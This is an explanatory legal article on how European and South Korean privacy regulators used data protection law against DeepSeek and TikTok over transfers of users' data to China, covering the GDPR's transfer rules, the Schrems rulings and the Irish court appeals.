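# Data protection law as a national security screen for foreign AI models

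## How can a privacy law keep a foreign AI service out of a country?

Data protection law, or privacy law, governs what organisations may do with information about people. Legislators wrote it to protect individuals from the companies and public offices that hold their records, but since January 2025 the regulators who enforce it have used it to restrict DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service. One of their complaints is that users' data go to China, where the state may be able to read them.

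DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, set up in 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released a reasoning model called R1 (DeepSeek, 2025). Anyone could chat with R1 on the company's website or send it requests from their own software through a paid programming interface (API). They could also download the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, alter and sell them. A week later the DeepSeek app led the free apps in Apple's US store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025).

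Regulators began writing to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, when the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, asked which personal data the company collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis. It also asked what the company had trained its models on, and whether it kept the data on servers in China. Irish officials sent their own questions within 24 hours, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a note published that February by the law firm Lewis Silkin. French and South Korean regulators announced theirs by the end of January, and the Dutch and Luxembourg authorities were warning users by 3 February.

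DeepSeek's own terms said that all the user data it collected went to servers in China. Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) lists chat and search history, device details, IP addresses and, at least on paper, keystroke patterns. Rival chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude collected about as much, but DeepSeek differed in where the data went and which government could demand it. The danger was still hypothetical at that point, since nobody had publicly reported Chinese officials using the app to look up Americans. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at Yale, argued that chat data in bulk could still feed phishing or manipulation campaigns. Sacks also pointed out that China already had other ways to get Americans' data, and Chinese hackers had recently broken into the US Treasury and several telecom companies. Those other ways affect how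 much a country gains by keeping one app out.

### What the GDPR covers

The European cases fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 1, its aims are to protect people's fundamental rights, particularly over their personal data, and to let those data move freely within the Union. National security is not among them. Article 2 excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, and the preamble gives national security as an example. A privacy regulator worried about Chinese intelligence therefore cannot ban an app on that ground and has to find a breach of a rule that protects individuals.

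A privacy law can apply to a foreign AI service because its rules are broad. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable person, which includes whatever users type into a chatbot about themselves or others. Someone who asks for help with an angry email to a landlord discloses two names, an address and details of the dispute. Processing means almost anything done with such data, including collecting, storing, consulting and erasing them. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles them on the controller's behalf.

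Under DeepSeek's February 2026 privacy policy, the Hangzhou company itself is the data controller for its chatbot and may use what people type to train its models (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek asks users not to enter sensitive details such as health or religion, but they can still do so.

### Reaching a company with no office in Europe

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR applies to processing in the context of a company's European office's activities, wherever the computers are. DeepSeek had no European office when the letters arrived, so the relevant provision was Article 3(2). It applies the GDPR to companies without a European office if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the Union (point (a)) or monitor how people behave there (point (b)). The users' nationality is irrelevant.

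The law's reach depends largely on the word "offering", which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body that brings together the national regulators, interpreted in its 2019 guidelines as deliberately targeting people in the Union. Having a website that people in Europe can open is not enough. Better signs are advertising in a member state, a European domain name, delivery to European addresses, or a language or currency that is foreign to the company's own country. The law covers a Turkish website that sells photo albums in French, Dutch and German, takes euros and ships to France and Germany. It does not cover an Australian news app that requires an Australian phone number, even when a subscriber reads the news on holiday in Germany.

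A chatbot ships nothing, and it can answer in Italian because its training data included Italian, even if no one planned an Italian launch. DeepSeek told the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante disagreed in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), an order issued two days after its first letter to the company. The website still opened and people who had already registered could still log in, so in its view DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy.

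That finding is rather thin when measured against the EDPB's list. The app's earlier availability in the Italian stores was probably better evidence of an offer. DeepSeek has since weakened its own case. Its current privacy policy has a clause for European users and names a representative in the EU, as Article 27 requires of companies that fall under Article 3(2).

Having no EU office also exposed DeepSeek to separate action by each national regulator. A company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to one lead regulator, in the country of its main office, under an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company with no establishment in the EU cannot use this arrangement, even if it names a representative there. Each national regulator may then proceed by itself, so Italy's Garante could act first without the others' agreement. In *DeepSeek One Year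 Later*, Christakis and Raj (2026) found an inquiry, a warning or a complaint about DeepSeek in thirteen EU countries, nearly all within three weeks of the Garante's first letter.

### Why an order to stop processing is a ban

Article 58 of the European Union regulation gives every national regulator the same powers. It can demand information, as the Garante did. It can warn or reprimand a company, or order it to put its processing right by a certain date. For a foreign chatbot two other powers matter more:

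- Article 58(2)(f) lets the regulator impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing".
- Article 58(2)(j) lets it suspend data flows to a recipient outside the EU. This power goes with the GDPR's separate rules on transfers, which restrict passing personal data to another organisation in a country outside the European Economic Area.

The company can challenge any of these in court.

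Regulators can also impose fines, and Article 83 of the European Union regulation sets two ceilings. For violations such as poor security or failing to appoint an EU representative, the ceiling is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaching the basic principles, people's rights or the data transfer rules, or for ignoring a regulator's order, it is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only when turnover is above €500 million, so the fixed sum is likely to be the limit for a young company with a free chatbot. The regulator would also have to collect the fine from a firm that may own nothing in Europe.

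The order to stop processing is the more serious threat because a chatbot company, unlike most businesses, can rarely operate under one. A shoe shop that may no longer profile its customers can still sell shoes. To answer a question, a chatbot company must receive the prompt, connect it to an account or a session, run it through the model and send back the reply, and each of those steps normally counts as processing personal data. A service could in theory avoid this by having no accounts, keeping no logs and refusing every prompt that mentions a person, but no company sells one. An order against processing the data of people in Italy therefore bars the company from answering them.

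Lewis Silkin's lawyers described the Italian order as effectively a ban, although on paper it only limits processing. Privacy lawyers have long made this point. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, judged in *Cease processing orders under the GDPR*, its account of a talk by Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, that such an order may affect an organisation as much as a fine, if not more.

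A ban ordered under Article 58(2) of the GDPR binds only the company. The article does not let a privacy regulator order internet providers to block a website, so a company with no European assets to lose can ignore the ban and keep its site running.

### Hosted services and open weights

All of this concerns the hosted service, meaning an app, website or API through which people send prompts to a model on the provider's own servers. If a woman in Turin types her symptoms into DeepSeek's website, her words go straight to the Hangzhou company's servers in China. The company is the data controller, and the Chinese authorities can ask it for what she wrote.

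Now suppose that a hospital in the same city downloads the open weights of R1 and runs the model on its own machines. The hospital is the controller and owes its patients the usual GDPR duties, but its prompts stay in the building and DeepSeek receives no data. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, accepts that running the model locally removes the flow of data to China and the exposure to Chinese disclosure laws. Local use does not remove faults in the weights, such as political censorship learned in training or weak resistance to malicious instructions, and data protection law barely addresses those.

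Some less obvious arrangements fall between the woman's case and the hospital's. A European developer can build an app on DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek's policy treats that developer as the controller of the app's data, but the prompts still go to DeepSeek, and the app's users may not know this. Or a cloud company in Frankfurt can host the published weights and sell access to them, so people use a Chinese model through a service that sends nothing to China. A regulator can learn very little from the model's name and needs to know whose servers run it.

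### Three tests for a security screen

A de facto security screen is a rule that has another stated purpose but in practice keeps out services because of which state could access their data. A declared security measure is a ban, review or procurement order legally based on national security, such as Australia's decision of 4 February 2025 to bar DeepSeek from government devices.

The definition depends on how a rule works in practice, which can be examined through its trigger, selectivity and effect. It deliberately leaves out motive, so officials can operate a security screen without thinking about spies. Nor does the label imply that privacy is a pretext. If a foreign intelligence service can read someone's medical questions, that person has lost privacy in the most ordinary sense, and a privacy law that ignored this would be a poor one.

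The trigger test is whether access by a foreign state decides the case. One way to apply it is to consider whether the order would still stand if the company had moved its European users' data to Dublin, beyond the reach of the authorities at home, and changed nothing else. In Italy it probably would, because the Garante also found other breaches, including an English-only privacy policy and the missing representative. Where a regulator relies instead on the Chinese state's power to demand data, the order would fall. The company could quickly translate its privacy policy, but it has no power to change Chinese law, so the second kind of order is much harder for it to resolve.

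Selectivity, meaning whether the rule falls more heavily on firms from rival states, is harder to judge. The text of the GDPR does not settle the question, because Articles 3, 58 and 83 single out no country. The test is how regulators treat similar firms, and DeepSeek was not quite comparable to other firms. It launched with obvious gaps in its paperwork, and within days security researchers found one of its databases open to the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included chat histories. A strict response to these failures is weak evidence of bias against China. The Garante had also blocked ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, for some weeks in 2023 over similar failures to inform users and to give a legal basis. Better evidence would be regulators treating a Chinese and an American company differently after both did the same thing with the same data.

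The effect test is whether the service actually stays out, which is easy to confuse with whether a regulator has issued an order. On the day of the Italian order, the DeepSeek app was gone from the Italian stores, but the website still worked. A year later, Christakis reports, the order remained in force. In South Korea, DeepSeek withdrew its app at the regulator's request, changed its practices and returned to the stores after about ten weeks, so any barrier was temporary. Luxembourg and Lithuania only advised people to be careful, which does not stop anyone determined to use the service. Applying this test properly requires figures on use as well as legal documents, because people who lose the app can still open the website or use the same model on someone else's servers.

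## When does European law forbid sending personal data to China?

Chapter V of the GDPR lets a company send personal data to any country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), as long as the data keep roughly the protection they had at home. For China that is very hard to show, largely because of what the Chinese state can demand from companies. A transfer case can therefore be decided on foreign state access alone, unlike the Garante's case against DeepSeek.

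### Three ways to send data abroad

The easiest way to send personal data abroad lawfully is under an adequacy decision, made under Article 45 of the GDPR. The European Commission studies a country's laws, including those that let police and intelligence services obtain data. If it finds that they protect personal data well enough, companies may send data there as freely as within the EU. China has no adequacy decision. The Commission has renewed its decisions for the UK until December 2031 and adopted one for Brazil in January 2026, according to *Data Transfers in 2025*, a review by the law firm Arthur Cox. The decision for the United States covers only companies that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

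Without an adequacy decision, a company can use Article 46, which requires "appropriate safeguards", enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. Most companies choose standard contractual clauses (SCCs), a contract written by the Commission and signed by the European sender and the foreign recipient. Under the 2021 version, the recipient agrees to submit to a European regulator, to give notice when a public authority requests the data, and to compensate anyone it harms by breaking the clauses. People whose data are transferred can sue on the contract in European courts, although they never signed it. No regulator has to approve the transfer beforehand, so a company can send data for years before a regulator reviews its reasoning.

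Article 49 allows some exceptions, called derogations, including when a person explicitly consents to a transfer after being warned of the risks. Another applies when the transfer is necessary for a contract with that person, as when a travel agent sends a customer's name to a hotel in Shanghai. Regulators read these exceptions narrowly, so a consent box is unlikely to cover a chatbot company's constant transfer of prompts, which is very different from a single hotel booking.

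### How foreign surveillance law became part of the test

In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish privacy regulator that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States. Edward Snowden had just revealed how much the US National Security Agency collected from internet companies. The regulator declined to investigate, because the Commission had already accepted a scheme called Safe Harbour as adequate protection.

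The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which struck down the Safe Harbour decision in October 2015 in the judgment known as *Schrems I*. The court held that "adequate" protection must be essentially equivalent to the protection in the EU, though it need not take the same form. It also held that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the core of the right to private life, and that people must have some way to go to court over their data.

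Facebook also relied on SCCs, and Schrems complained about those too. *Schrems II*, decided in July 2020, recognised that the clauses bind only the parties that sign them, not governments, so a recipient may promise confidentiality and still have to open its files to local authorities. The court kept the clauses valid but made the sender responsible for checking, before any data leave, whether the recipient can keep its promises under local law. If it can't, the sender may add protections. If those don't close the gap, the sender must stop the transfer, and if it doesn't, the regulator must stop it. The same judgment struck down Privacy Shield, the successor to Safe Harbour, because American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no proper tribunal in which to contest them.

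The EDPB then listed four guarantees to look for in a foreign surveillance law: clear and accessible rules, limits to what is necessary and proportionate, independent oversight, and effective remedies for individuals. Its 2021 recommendations also cover the extra protections, known as supplementary measures, such as encryption. Encryption works if only the sender holds the key, because officials who seize the files can't read them. But the EDPB could think of no effective technical measure for cases where the recipient needs to read the data and the authorities in its country have excessive powers. This would normally apply to a language model on a Chinese server, because it has to process the prompt in readable form to answer it.

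### Whose security laws count

Article 2(2) excludes the member states' own national security work from the GDPR, so the regulation does not apply to a French intelligence agency that taps a cable. Yet a French company that wants to send customer records to Shanghai must assess what Chinese intelligence agencies could do with them, and the French regulator can halt the transfer if the risk is too great.

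In *Schrems II*, the referring Irish court asked whether the GDPR applied at all where a foreign state might use the data for its own security. The judges answered that it did, because a company sending data to another company for commercial reasons is doing business, whatever a foreign agency may do with the data later. The treaty clause that reserves national security to the member states does not cover the United States, which is not one. The legislators also clearly meant foreign security law to count, since Article 45(2) of the GDPR tells the Commission to weigh a country's laws on defence, national security and official access to data before declaring its data protection adequate.

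This approach is legally coherent but open to the charge of a double standard, because the EU's Court of Justice measures foreign law against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and not against what European agencies actually do. A German firm can store data in Hungary without assessing Hungarian intelligence law. The charge is weakened by the fact that people can challenge a member state's surveillance at the European Court of Human Rights. In October 2020 the court also held, in a case that the campaign group Privacy International had brought against British agencies, that EU law applies when a state orders telecoms companies to hand over data. Surveillance that European agencies carry out with their own equipment still falls outside the GDPR.

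### What Chinese law requires of companies

Four Chinese laws have been at the centre of the European argument:

- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it.
- The Counter-Espionage Law, which China rewrote in 2023, lets state security officers inspect and collect relevant documents and data, and obliges companies to cooperate.
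- Article 18 of the Anti-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires telecoms and internet companies to give the police and state security agencies technical interfaces, decryption and other help in preventing and investigating terrorism.
- The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires network operators to give technical support to the same agencies when they protect national security or investigate crime.

Many countries can compel companies to hand over records, so the existence of such a power does little to settle whether a transfer is lawful. The test under the *Schrems* judgments is who limits the power and how people can challenge its use. The most useful evidence on this for China comes from TikTok, whose lawyers had to assess Chinese law so that the company could use SCCs. Their findings appear in *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), the Irish Data Protection Commission's full decision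 on the company.

TikTok's lawyers found that people have a fair number of formal rights under Chinese law, such as bringing an administrative lawsuit or suing a private company for breaching their privacy. But the authorities may order a company to keep a data request confidential, and they have no specific duty to tell the person once the surveillance is over. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires public bodies to give notice, except where secrecy applies or notice would impede their work. TikTok had found no evidence, though, that giving notice had become a practice, and someone who never learns of a request can't realistically challenge it. TikTok concluded that parts of the Chinese system ruled out a finding of essential equivalence, even with the standard clauses in place.

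### What counts as a transfer

Chapter V applies only to a "transfer", a word the GDPR never defines. The EDPB filled the gap in its Guidelines 05/2021, which it finalised in 2023. A transfer takes place when three conditions hold:

1. The GDPR applies to the sender, a controller or processor, for the processing in question.
2. The sender discloses the data to another controller or processor, or otherwise makes them available to it.
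3. That recipient is in a country outside the EEA, whether or not the GDPR also applies to the recipient.

In one of the EDPB's examples, Maria, who lives in Italy, orders a dress from a clothing website run by a company in Singapore with no presence in the EU. She enters the details the company needs to deliver the dress to Rome. Her data go to Singapore, but this does not count as a transfer, because Maria is a customer giving her own details, not a controller or processor.

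A DeepSeek user in Turin sends prompts directly to the company in Hangzhou, much like a customer ordering from a foreign dress shop, so on the EDPB's reading Chapter V does not cover that step. The rest of the GDPR still applies. The EDPB's guidelines add that a controller's general duties of security and accountability require it to take account of foreign law, which may mean giving up an operation. A transfer does occur if DeepSeek passes the prompts to a separate cloud company in China, or if a European developer uses DeepSeek's API. Berlin's privacy regulator nevertheless treated DeepSeek's own collection of user data as an unlawful transfer in 2025.

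The definition has a slightly perverse result. A Chinese company that opens a European office and makes it responsible for users' data must comply with all of Chapter V when its staff in China use those data, while a company that serves Europeans directly from China may avoid much of it.

Data can also count as transferred while they stay on a European server, because making them available to a separate organisation abroad is enough. TikTok transferred data this way by letting a sister company in China open them. An employee who opens the employer's files on a business trip abroad is not a separate organisation, so that is not a transfer.

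### The TikTok decision

TikTok belongs to ByteDance, a Chinese company, but its lead regulator in Europe is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) because its main European establishment is in Ireland. The DPC opened its inquiry in September 2021 and covered the period from 29 July 2020 to 17 May 2023. During that time TikTok stored European users' data in Singapore and the United States, and staff of ByteDance companies in China could access it remotely.

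TikTok admitted that Chinese law fell short, but argued in its defence that this did not matter because Chinese authorities could not lawfully compel anyone to hand over data stored outside China. It called this the territoriality principle and supported it with reports from Ke Xu, a law professor in Beijing, who described it as the rule that a government regulates acts within its own territory. TikTok said that it had also taken supplementary measures, such as access controls.

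An engineer in Beijing who opens a European user's record is acting in Chinese territory, wherever the server is. In its summary of the decision, the Data Protection Commission (2025) noted that remote access led to processing on computer systems in China. TikTok had not made clear whether the four laws could apply to data processed this way, so it could not choose suitable protections or show that they worked.

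TikTok also argued that Europeans did not need remedies in China because they could sue in Ireland under the standard clauses. The DPC accepted that remedies may be in either place. But it cited *Schrems II* for the point that European authorities may be unable to do much about what happens to data in another country, so supervision there is important too. The DPC also took the preliminary view that the derogations could not cover transfers as repetitive and continuous as TikTok's.

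On 30 April 2025 the DPC found that TikTok had infringed Article 46(1) by failing to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" essentially equivalent protection, and fined it €485 million. It added €45 million for a breach of the duty to inform users, because TikTok's 2021 privacy policy had neither named China nor mentioned remote access. TikTok had corrected the policy in December 2022. The DPC also ordered the company to suspend the transfers and to stop any processing in China of data that its staff had obtained through remote access. Both orders were to take effect after six months. Regulators across the EEA had seen the draft decision, and none objected.

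TikTok infringed the law by failing to rule out access by Chinese officials to Europeans' data. The DPC did not have to find that any official had ever looked at the data. According to an Irish High Court judge, Mr Justice Mulcahy (2025), TikTok's head of digital rights swore that no Chinese authority had ever asked the company for any. Security officials reason in much the same way when they assess a foreign supplier, and this is probably the closest that European privacy law comes to security screening.

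TikTok had told the DPC throughout its inquiry that it stored no European user data in China. In the spring of 2025 it admitted that some had been stored there, because its internal helpdesk ran on Chinese servers and support agents had sometimes pasted personal data into a free-text box. TikTok moved the data out, but the DPC opened a second inquiry into the storage that July.

### Whether the transfers had to stop during the appeal

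TikTok appealed in May 2025. Under Irish law, an appeal automatically pauses the duty to pay a fine but not an order to suspend transfers, so TikTok asked the High Court to put the order on hold. The company also won permission to argue that the sections of Irish law behind the decision breached the Irish constitution, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025).

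The DPC conceded that the appeal raised serious questions, so the remaining dispute was over which test the court should apply and whose harm weighed more. TikTok told the court that compliance would cost billions of euros and move thousands of jobs out of China, and that its operations would not fully recover until 2029. The DPC pointed to the rights of TikTok's 159 million monthly users in the EEA. Mulcahy said those rights deserved "very considerable weight", according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*. He nevertheless granted the stay on 13 November 2025.

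Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok* quotes the judge's reasoning that the evidence of TikTok's loss was "robust" while harm to users' rights was "far from certain". That is a sensible way to weigh a short delay. But it is hard to square with Chapter V, because uncertainty about foreign access counts against the company under that chapter, yet it counted in TikTok's favour while the case was pending.

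The DPC appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing for the stricter test that EU judges use before they suspend an EU measure. It said the decision was in effect a joint European one because all the EEA's regulators had cooperated on it. On 30 April 2026, five judges dismissed the appeal and held that Irish procedural law supplies the test. Mr Justice Murray gave the lead judgment and Mr Justice Hogan (2026) gave a second in *TikTok Technology Limited & Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the stay would last for the relatively short time until the High Court ruled on the main appeal.

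Although the DPC lost, the ruling may make it harder for the next company to get a stay. According to *Raising the Bar*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Matheson, the court set out a seven-part framework that starts from a strong presumption that a regulator's decision is valid and should take effect. An AI firm without thousands of jobs at stake would also have a weaker case for a stay.

### What the High Court decided in June 2026

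The main appeal opened in March 2026. At the hearing, TikTok's lawyers called the DPC's worries about Chinese law "misplaced" (Gallagher, 2026, *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court*). On 3 June, Mulcahy (2026), in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*, rejected most of TikTok's eleven grounds of appeal and upheld both findings of infringement.

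The central dispute was over the burden of proof. TikTok argued that after *Schrems II* a company need only satisfy itself that the data are safe. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), Mulcahy thought this unworkable. He reasoned that if the law requires an assessment, the assessment must be adequate, and a regulator may check whether it supports its conclusions. The DPC therefore did not have to study Chinese law itself, and could find an infringement from a gap in TikTok's study alone.

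TikTok's distinction between storing data and viewing them also failed. When an engineer in Beijing loads data into a laptop's memory, even briefly, the data are processed in China, as Bateman explains in *Data transfers at the Irish courts*, a podcast on the ruling. TikTok had not assessed that risk. A Chinese AI company that put its servers in Frankfurt and kept its engineers in Hangzhou would avoid storing data in China, but it would still have to account for every support session and every sample of chats that staff in China open.

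Because the company carries the burden of proof, a European regulator can penalise transfers to China without ruling that Chinese law is inadequate, and Mulcahy did not need to rule on that either. Another company could in principle win with a better assessment, but it would have to show that four broadly worded laws, which agencies may apply in secret, could not reach data that its own staff read in China.

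The DPC went wrong in the orders that followed from its findings. In March 2025, after the regulator had circulated its draft decision, TikTok submitted a third report by Ke Xu on Chinese law, which the DPC refused to consider. The DPC had also dismissed Project Clover, TikTok's newer programme of European data centres and access controls, without properly explaining why. TikTok says that under Clover, staff in China can reach only less confidential data, in which codes replace anything that identifies a user. The DPC had objected in its draft that those staff still saw data in plain text, so Chinese authorities might too. That may well be right, but Mulcahy found that the regulator had given no basis for concluding that Clover's protections made no difference to the orders.

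The dates help to explain why these mistakes undid the orders but not the findings. The inquiry considered the Article 46 infringement only up to May 2023, so later measures could not undo it. A suspension order applies to future transfers, so current protections and the latest evidence on Chinese law are directly relevant to it. Mulcahy cancelled the corrective orders and sent the question of what should replace them back to the DPC.

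In the meantime, TikTok can keep giving staff in China access to European data, as The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* pointed out. On 30 June 2026 the DPC said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue fresh sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). By then, nearly five years after the inquiry began, no order to suspend the transfers had taken effect. The DPC does not appear to have issued a new order since.

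The June judgment left the €530 million fine standing but deferred TikTok's objections to its size. The same judge dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on 30 June. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, which can take years. The DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines in total and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

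## What did Italy and South Korea order DeepSeek to do?

Two days after first writing to DeepSeek, Italy's Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Irish regulator, by comparison, spent more than three and a half years on TikTok's transfers to China before it ordered anything. South Korea's regulator wrote to DeepSeek three days after the Garante did. It never ordered the company to stop, but it got far more of what it asked for than the Garante did.

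### Two letters and two replies

On 28 January 2025 the Garante wrote to the two DeepSeek companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, that run the service together. Among other things, it asked whether they trained their models on personal data scraped from the web and, if so, what they had told the people concerned. The companies replied the next day, denying that the GDPR applied to them. The Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the press release that announced the ban.

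DeepSeek launched in South Korea on 15 January. On 31 January the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent an official inquiry to DeepSeek's headquarters by email because the company had no representative in the country. A week later the PIPC told the public to use the service with caution and was also seeking DeepSeek's cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*. DeepSeek named a local agent on 10 February. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law in its global launch and offered to cooperate, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025).

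Within two weeks, DeepSeek told Italy's regulator that local law did not apply to it and apologised to South Korea's for neglecting local law. It had no office in either country, so its legal position hardly explains the difference.

### The Italian order

In order no. 33 of 30 January, the Garante declared DeepSeek's processing unlawful because it breached these parts of the GDPR:

- **Articles 12, 13 and 14**, on informing people. The privacy policy was only in English and left out required information.
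- **Article 6**, on legal grounds. The policy did not give the legal ground for each use of the data.
- **Chapter III**, on people's rights, such as seeing, correcting or erasing their data. Without the missing information, people could not properly exercise them.
- **Article 27**, on representatives. DeepSeek had not appointed one in the EU.
- **Article 31**, on cooperating with the regulator. The companies' reply had not cleared up the main questions.
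- **Article 32**, on security. DeepSeek stored the data in China, according to its own policy.

Most of these findings concern missing information. The Garante had looked at the app stores, the website, the privacy policy and one short reply. From these it could tell that DeepSeek had not stated a legal ground for each use of the data, but not whether DeepSeek had one.

The Article 32 finding is the only one about China, and the Garante gave it a single sentence. It did not cite the National Intelligence Law or any other Chinese law, or describe what could happen to the data in China. Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, for example through encryption and controls on who can open files, and does not mention particular countries. If storing data in China is a breach in itself, Article 32 is stricter than the transfer rules in Chapter V, which let a company try to show that the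 data are safe. The Garante could also have cited a more conventional security failing, DeepSeek's exposed database of chat logs, but did not.

Romano points out in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, a legal commentary from April 2025, that the Garante gave no view on the transfer rules in Chapter V. Romano argues that the real conflict is between Chapter V and the Chinese government's wide powers over personal data. That may well be right, but the Garante never adopted this reasoning. It had a decent reason to avoid Chapter V, which on the EDPB's reading does not cover prompts that users send straight to DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj credit the Garante with choosing its article more carefully than the Berlin regulator later did.

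Somewhat oddly, the Garante called the restriction "definitive" but imposed it as an urgent measure during an investigation it had only just opened. The restriction took effect as soon as the companies received the order. Ignoring it is a crime under Article 170 of Italy's privacy code and also exposes the companies to the GDPR's higher tier of fines. They had sixty days to challenge the order in an Italian court. The Garante set no conditions for lifting the restriction and no date for reviewing it, so DeepSeek could only infer what to fix from the breaches listed in the order.

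### What happened to the service in Italy

Italy's order had no visible effect on the day it was issued. DeepSeek had already removed its app from the Italian app stores, and its website stayed open. New users had trouble registering, but DeepSeek blamed this on large-scale attacks. Italy's consumer authority opened a case against DeepSeek later in 2025, which suggests that Italians could still use the chatbot.

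Christakis and Raj found the ban still in force in January 2026, and the Garante does not appear to have ended its investigation or issued a final decision since.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek repaired much of what the Garante had complained about. Its privacy policy dated 14 February 2025 has a section for Europe that gives a legal ground for each purpose for processing data and lists people's rights. On 28 May it appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna, as its EU representative. The most obvious remaining fault listed in the order is data storage in China. The Garante could now find other faults. Christakis and Raj note that the European terms still gave users no clear way to keep their prompts out of training and explained little about how DeepSeek gathers data from the web.

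### What the South Korean regulator found

The PIPC thought that DeepSeek would need considerable time to comply with Korean law, so it recommended that the company suspend the app first. DeepSeek withdrew it from the Korean stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February. The suspension covered only new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could open the website. Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* (2025) reports that people whose app store account was set to another country could still download the app. The PIPC did not go further because it thought a full ban "could be controversial" before it had officially established that DeepSeek was liable. The Garante, by contrast, had declared the processing unlawful at roughly the same stage.

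The inspection that followed was quick compared with the PIPC's earlier inspection of six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which took about five months. The PIPC published its DeepSeek findings on 24 April, the first results any regulator had published on the company, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

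Between 15 January and 15 February, DeepSeek sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking the users or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. The PIPC estimated that this affected about 1.5 million users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). That figure looks too high because it seems to multiply DeepSeek's roughly 50,000 daily Korean users by 30 days, which would count someone who used the app every day thirty times.

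One of the Chinese recipients was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek sent it details of users' devices, networks and apps, and the full text of their prompts. DeepSeek said that it used Volcano's cloud to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface, and that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance. The PIPC replied that neither purpose required the full prompts. By most accounts, DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on 10 April.

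This discovery has some bearing on the European cases, because if DeepSeek also passed Europeans' prompts to Volcano, Chapter V would apply to that step. The Garante had no evidence that it did, because the Garante acted before inspecting anything.

The PIPC's other findings resemble the Italian ones. DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in Chinese and English, and it didn't explain how the company deletes and protects data or whom to contact about privacy. Users could not opt out of having their prompts used for training. DeepSeek barred children under 14 but never checked anyone's age. It had also claimed the right to collect keystroke patterns, but told the PIPC that it had never collected them in any country and had written the clause before deciding what data it needed.

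DeepSeek fixed many of these faults during the inspection. On 17 March it began letting users opt out of training, and on 28 March it submitted a new privacy policy. It also added age checks and repaired several security weaknesses.

### Recommendations that turn into orders

DeepSeek received both corrective and improvement recommendations from the PIPC. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, the PIPC makes corrective recommendations when it finds a clear violation, and improvement recommendations when a violation is less certain but the company should still change something.

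| Corrective recommendations | Improvement recommendations |
|---|---|
| Establish a legal basis for sending data abroad | Follow the PIPC's stricter guidance for AI services |
| Immediately destroy the prompts sent to Volcano | Find and delete any data collected from children |
| Publish the privacy policy in Korean | Improve security in all systems that handle personal data |
| | Appoint a domestic representative |

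A corrective recommendation is not binding by itself. DeepSeek had ten days to accept the recommendations, and if it did, Korean law would treat them as a formal corrective order. DeepSeek would then have sixty days to report what it had done, and the PIPC planned at least two follow-up inspections, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses* (2025).

The Korean procedure works fairly well for foreign companies. If a regulator issues an order, the company can reply that the law does not apply to it, as DeepSeek told the Garante. Under the Korean procedure, the company binds itself by accepting, which makes it awkward to dispute the regulator's authority afterwards, but this only works if the company wants to accept.

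Nam Seok, who led the PIPC's investigation, told reporters that DeepSeek had suspended downloads of its app itself, without any formal measure by the PIPC. He said the company could decide when to resume them once it had accepted and carried out the recommendations.

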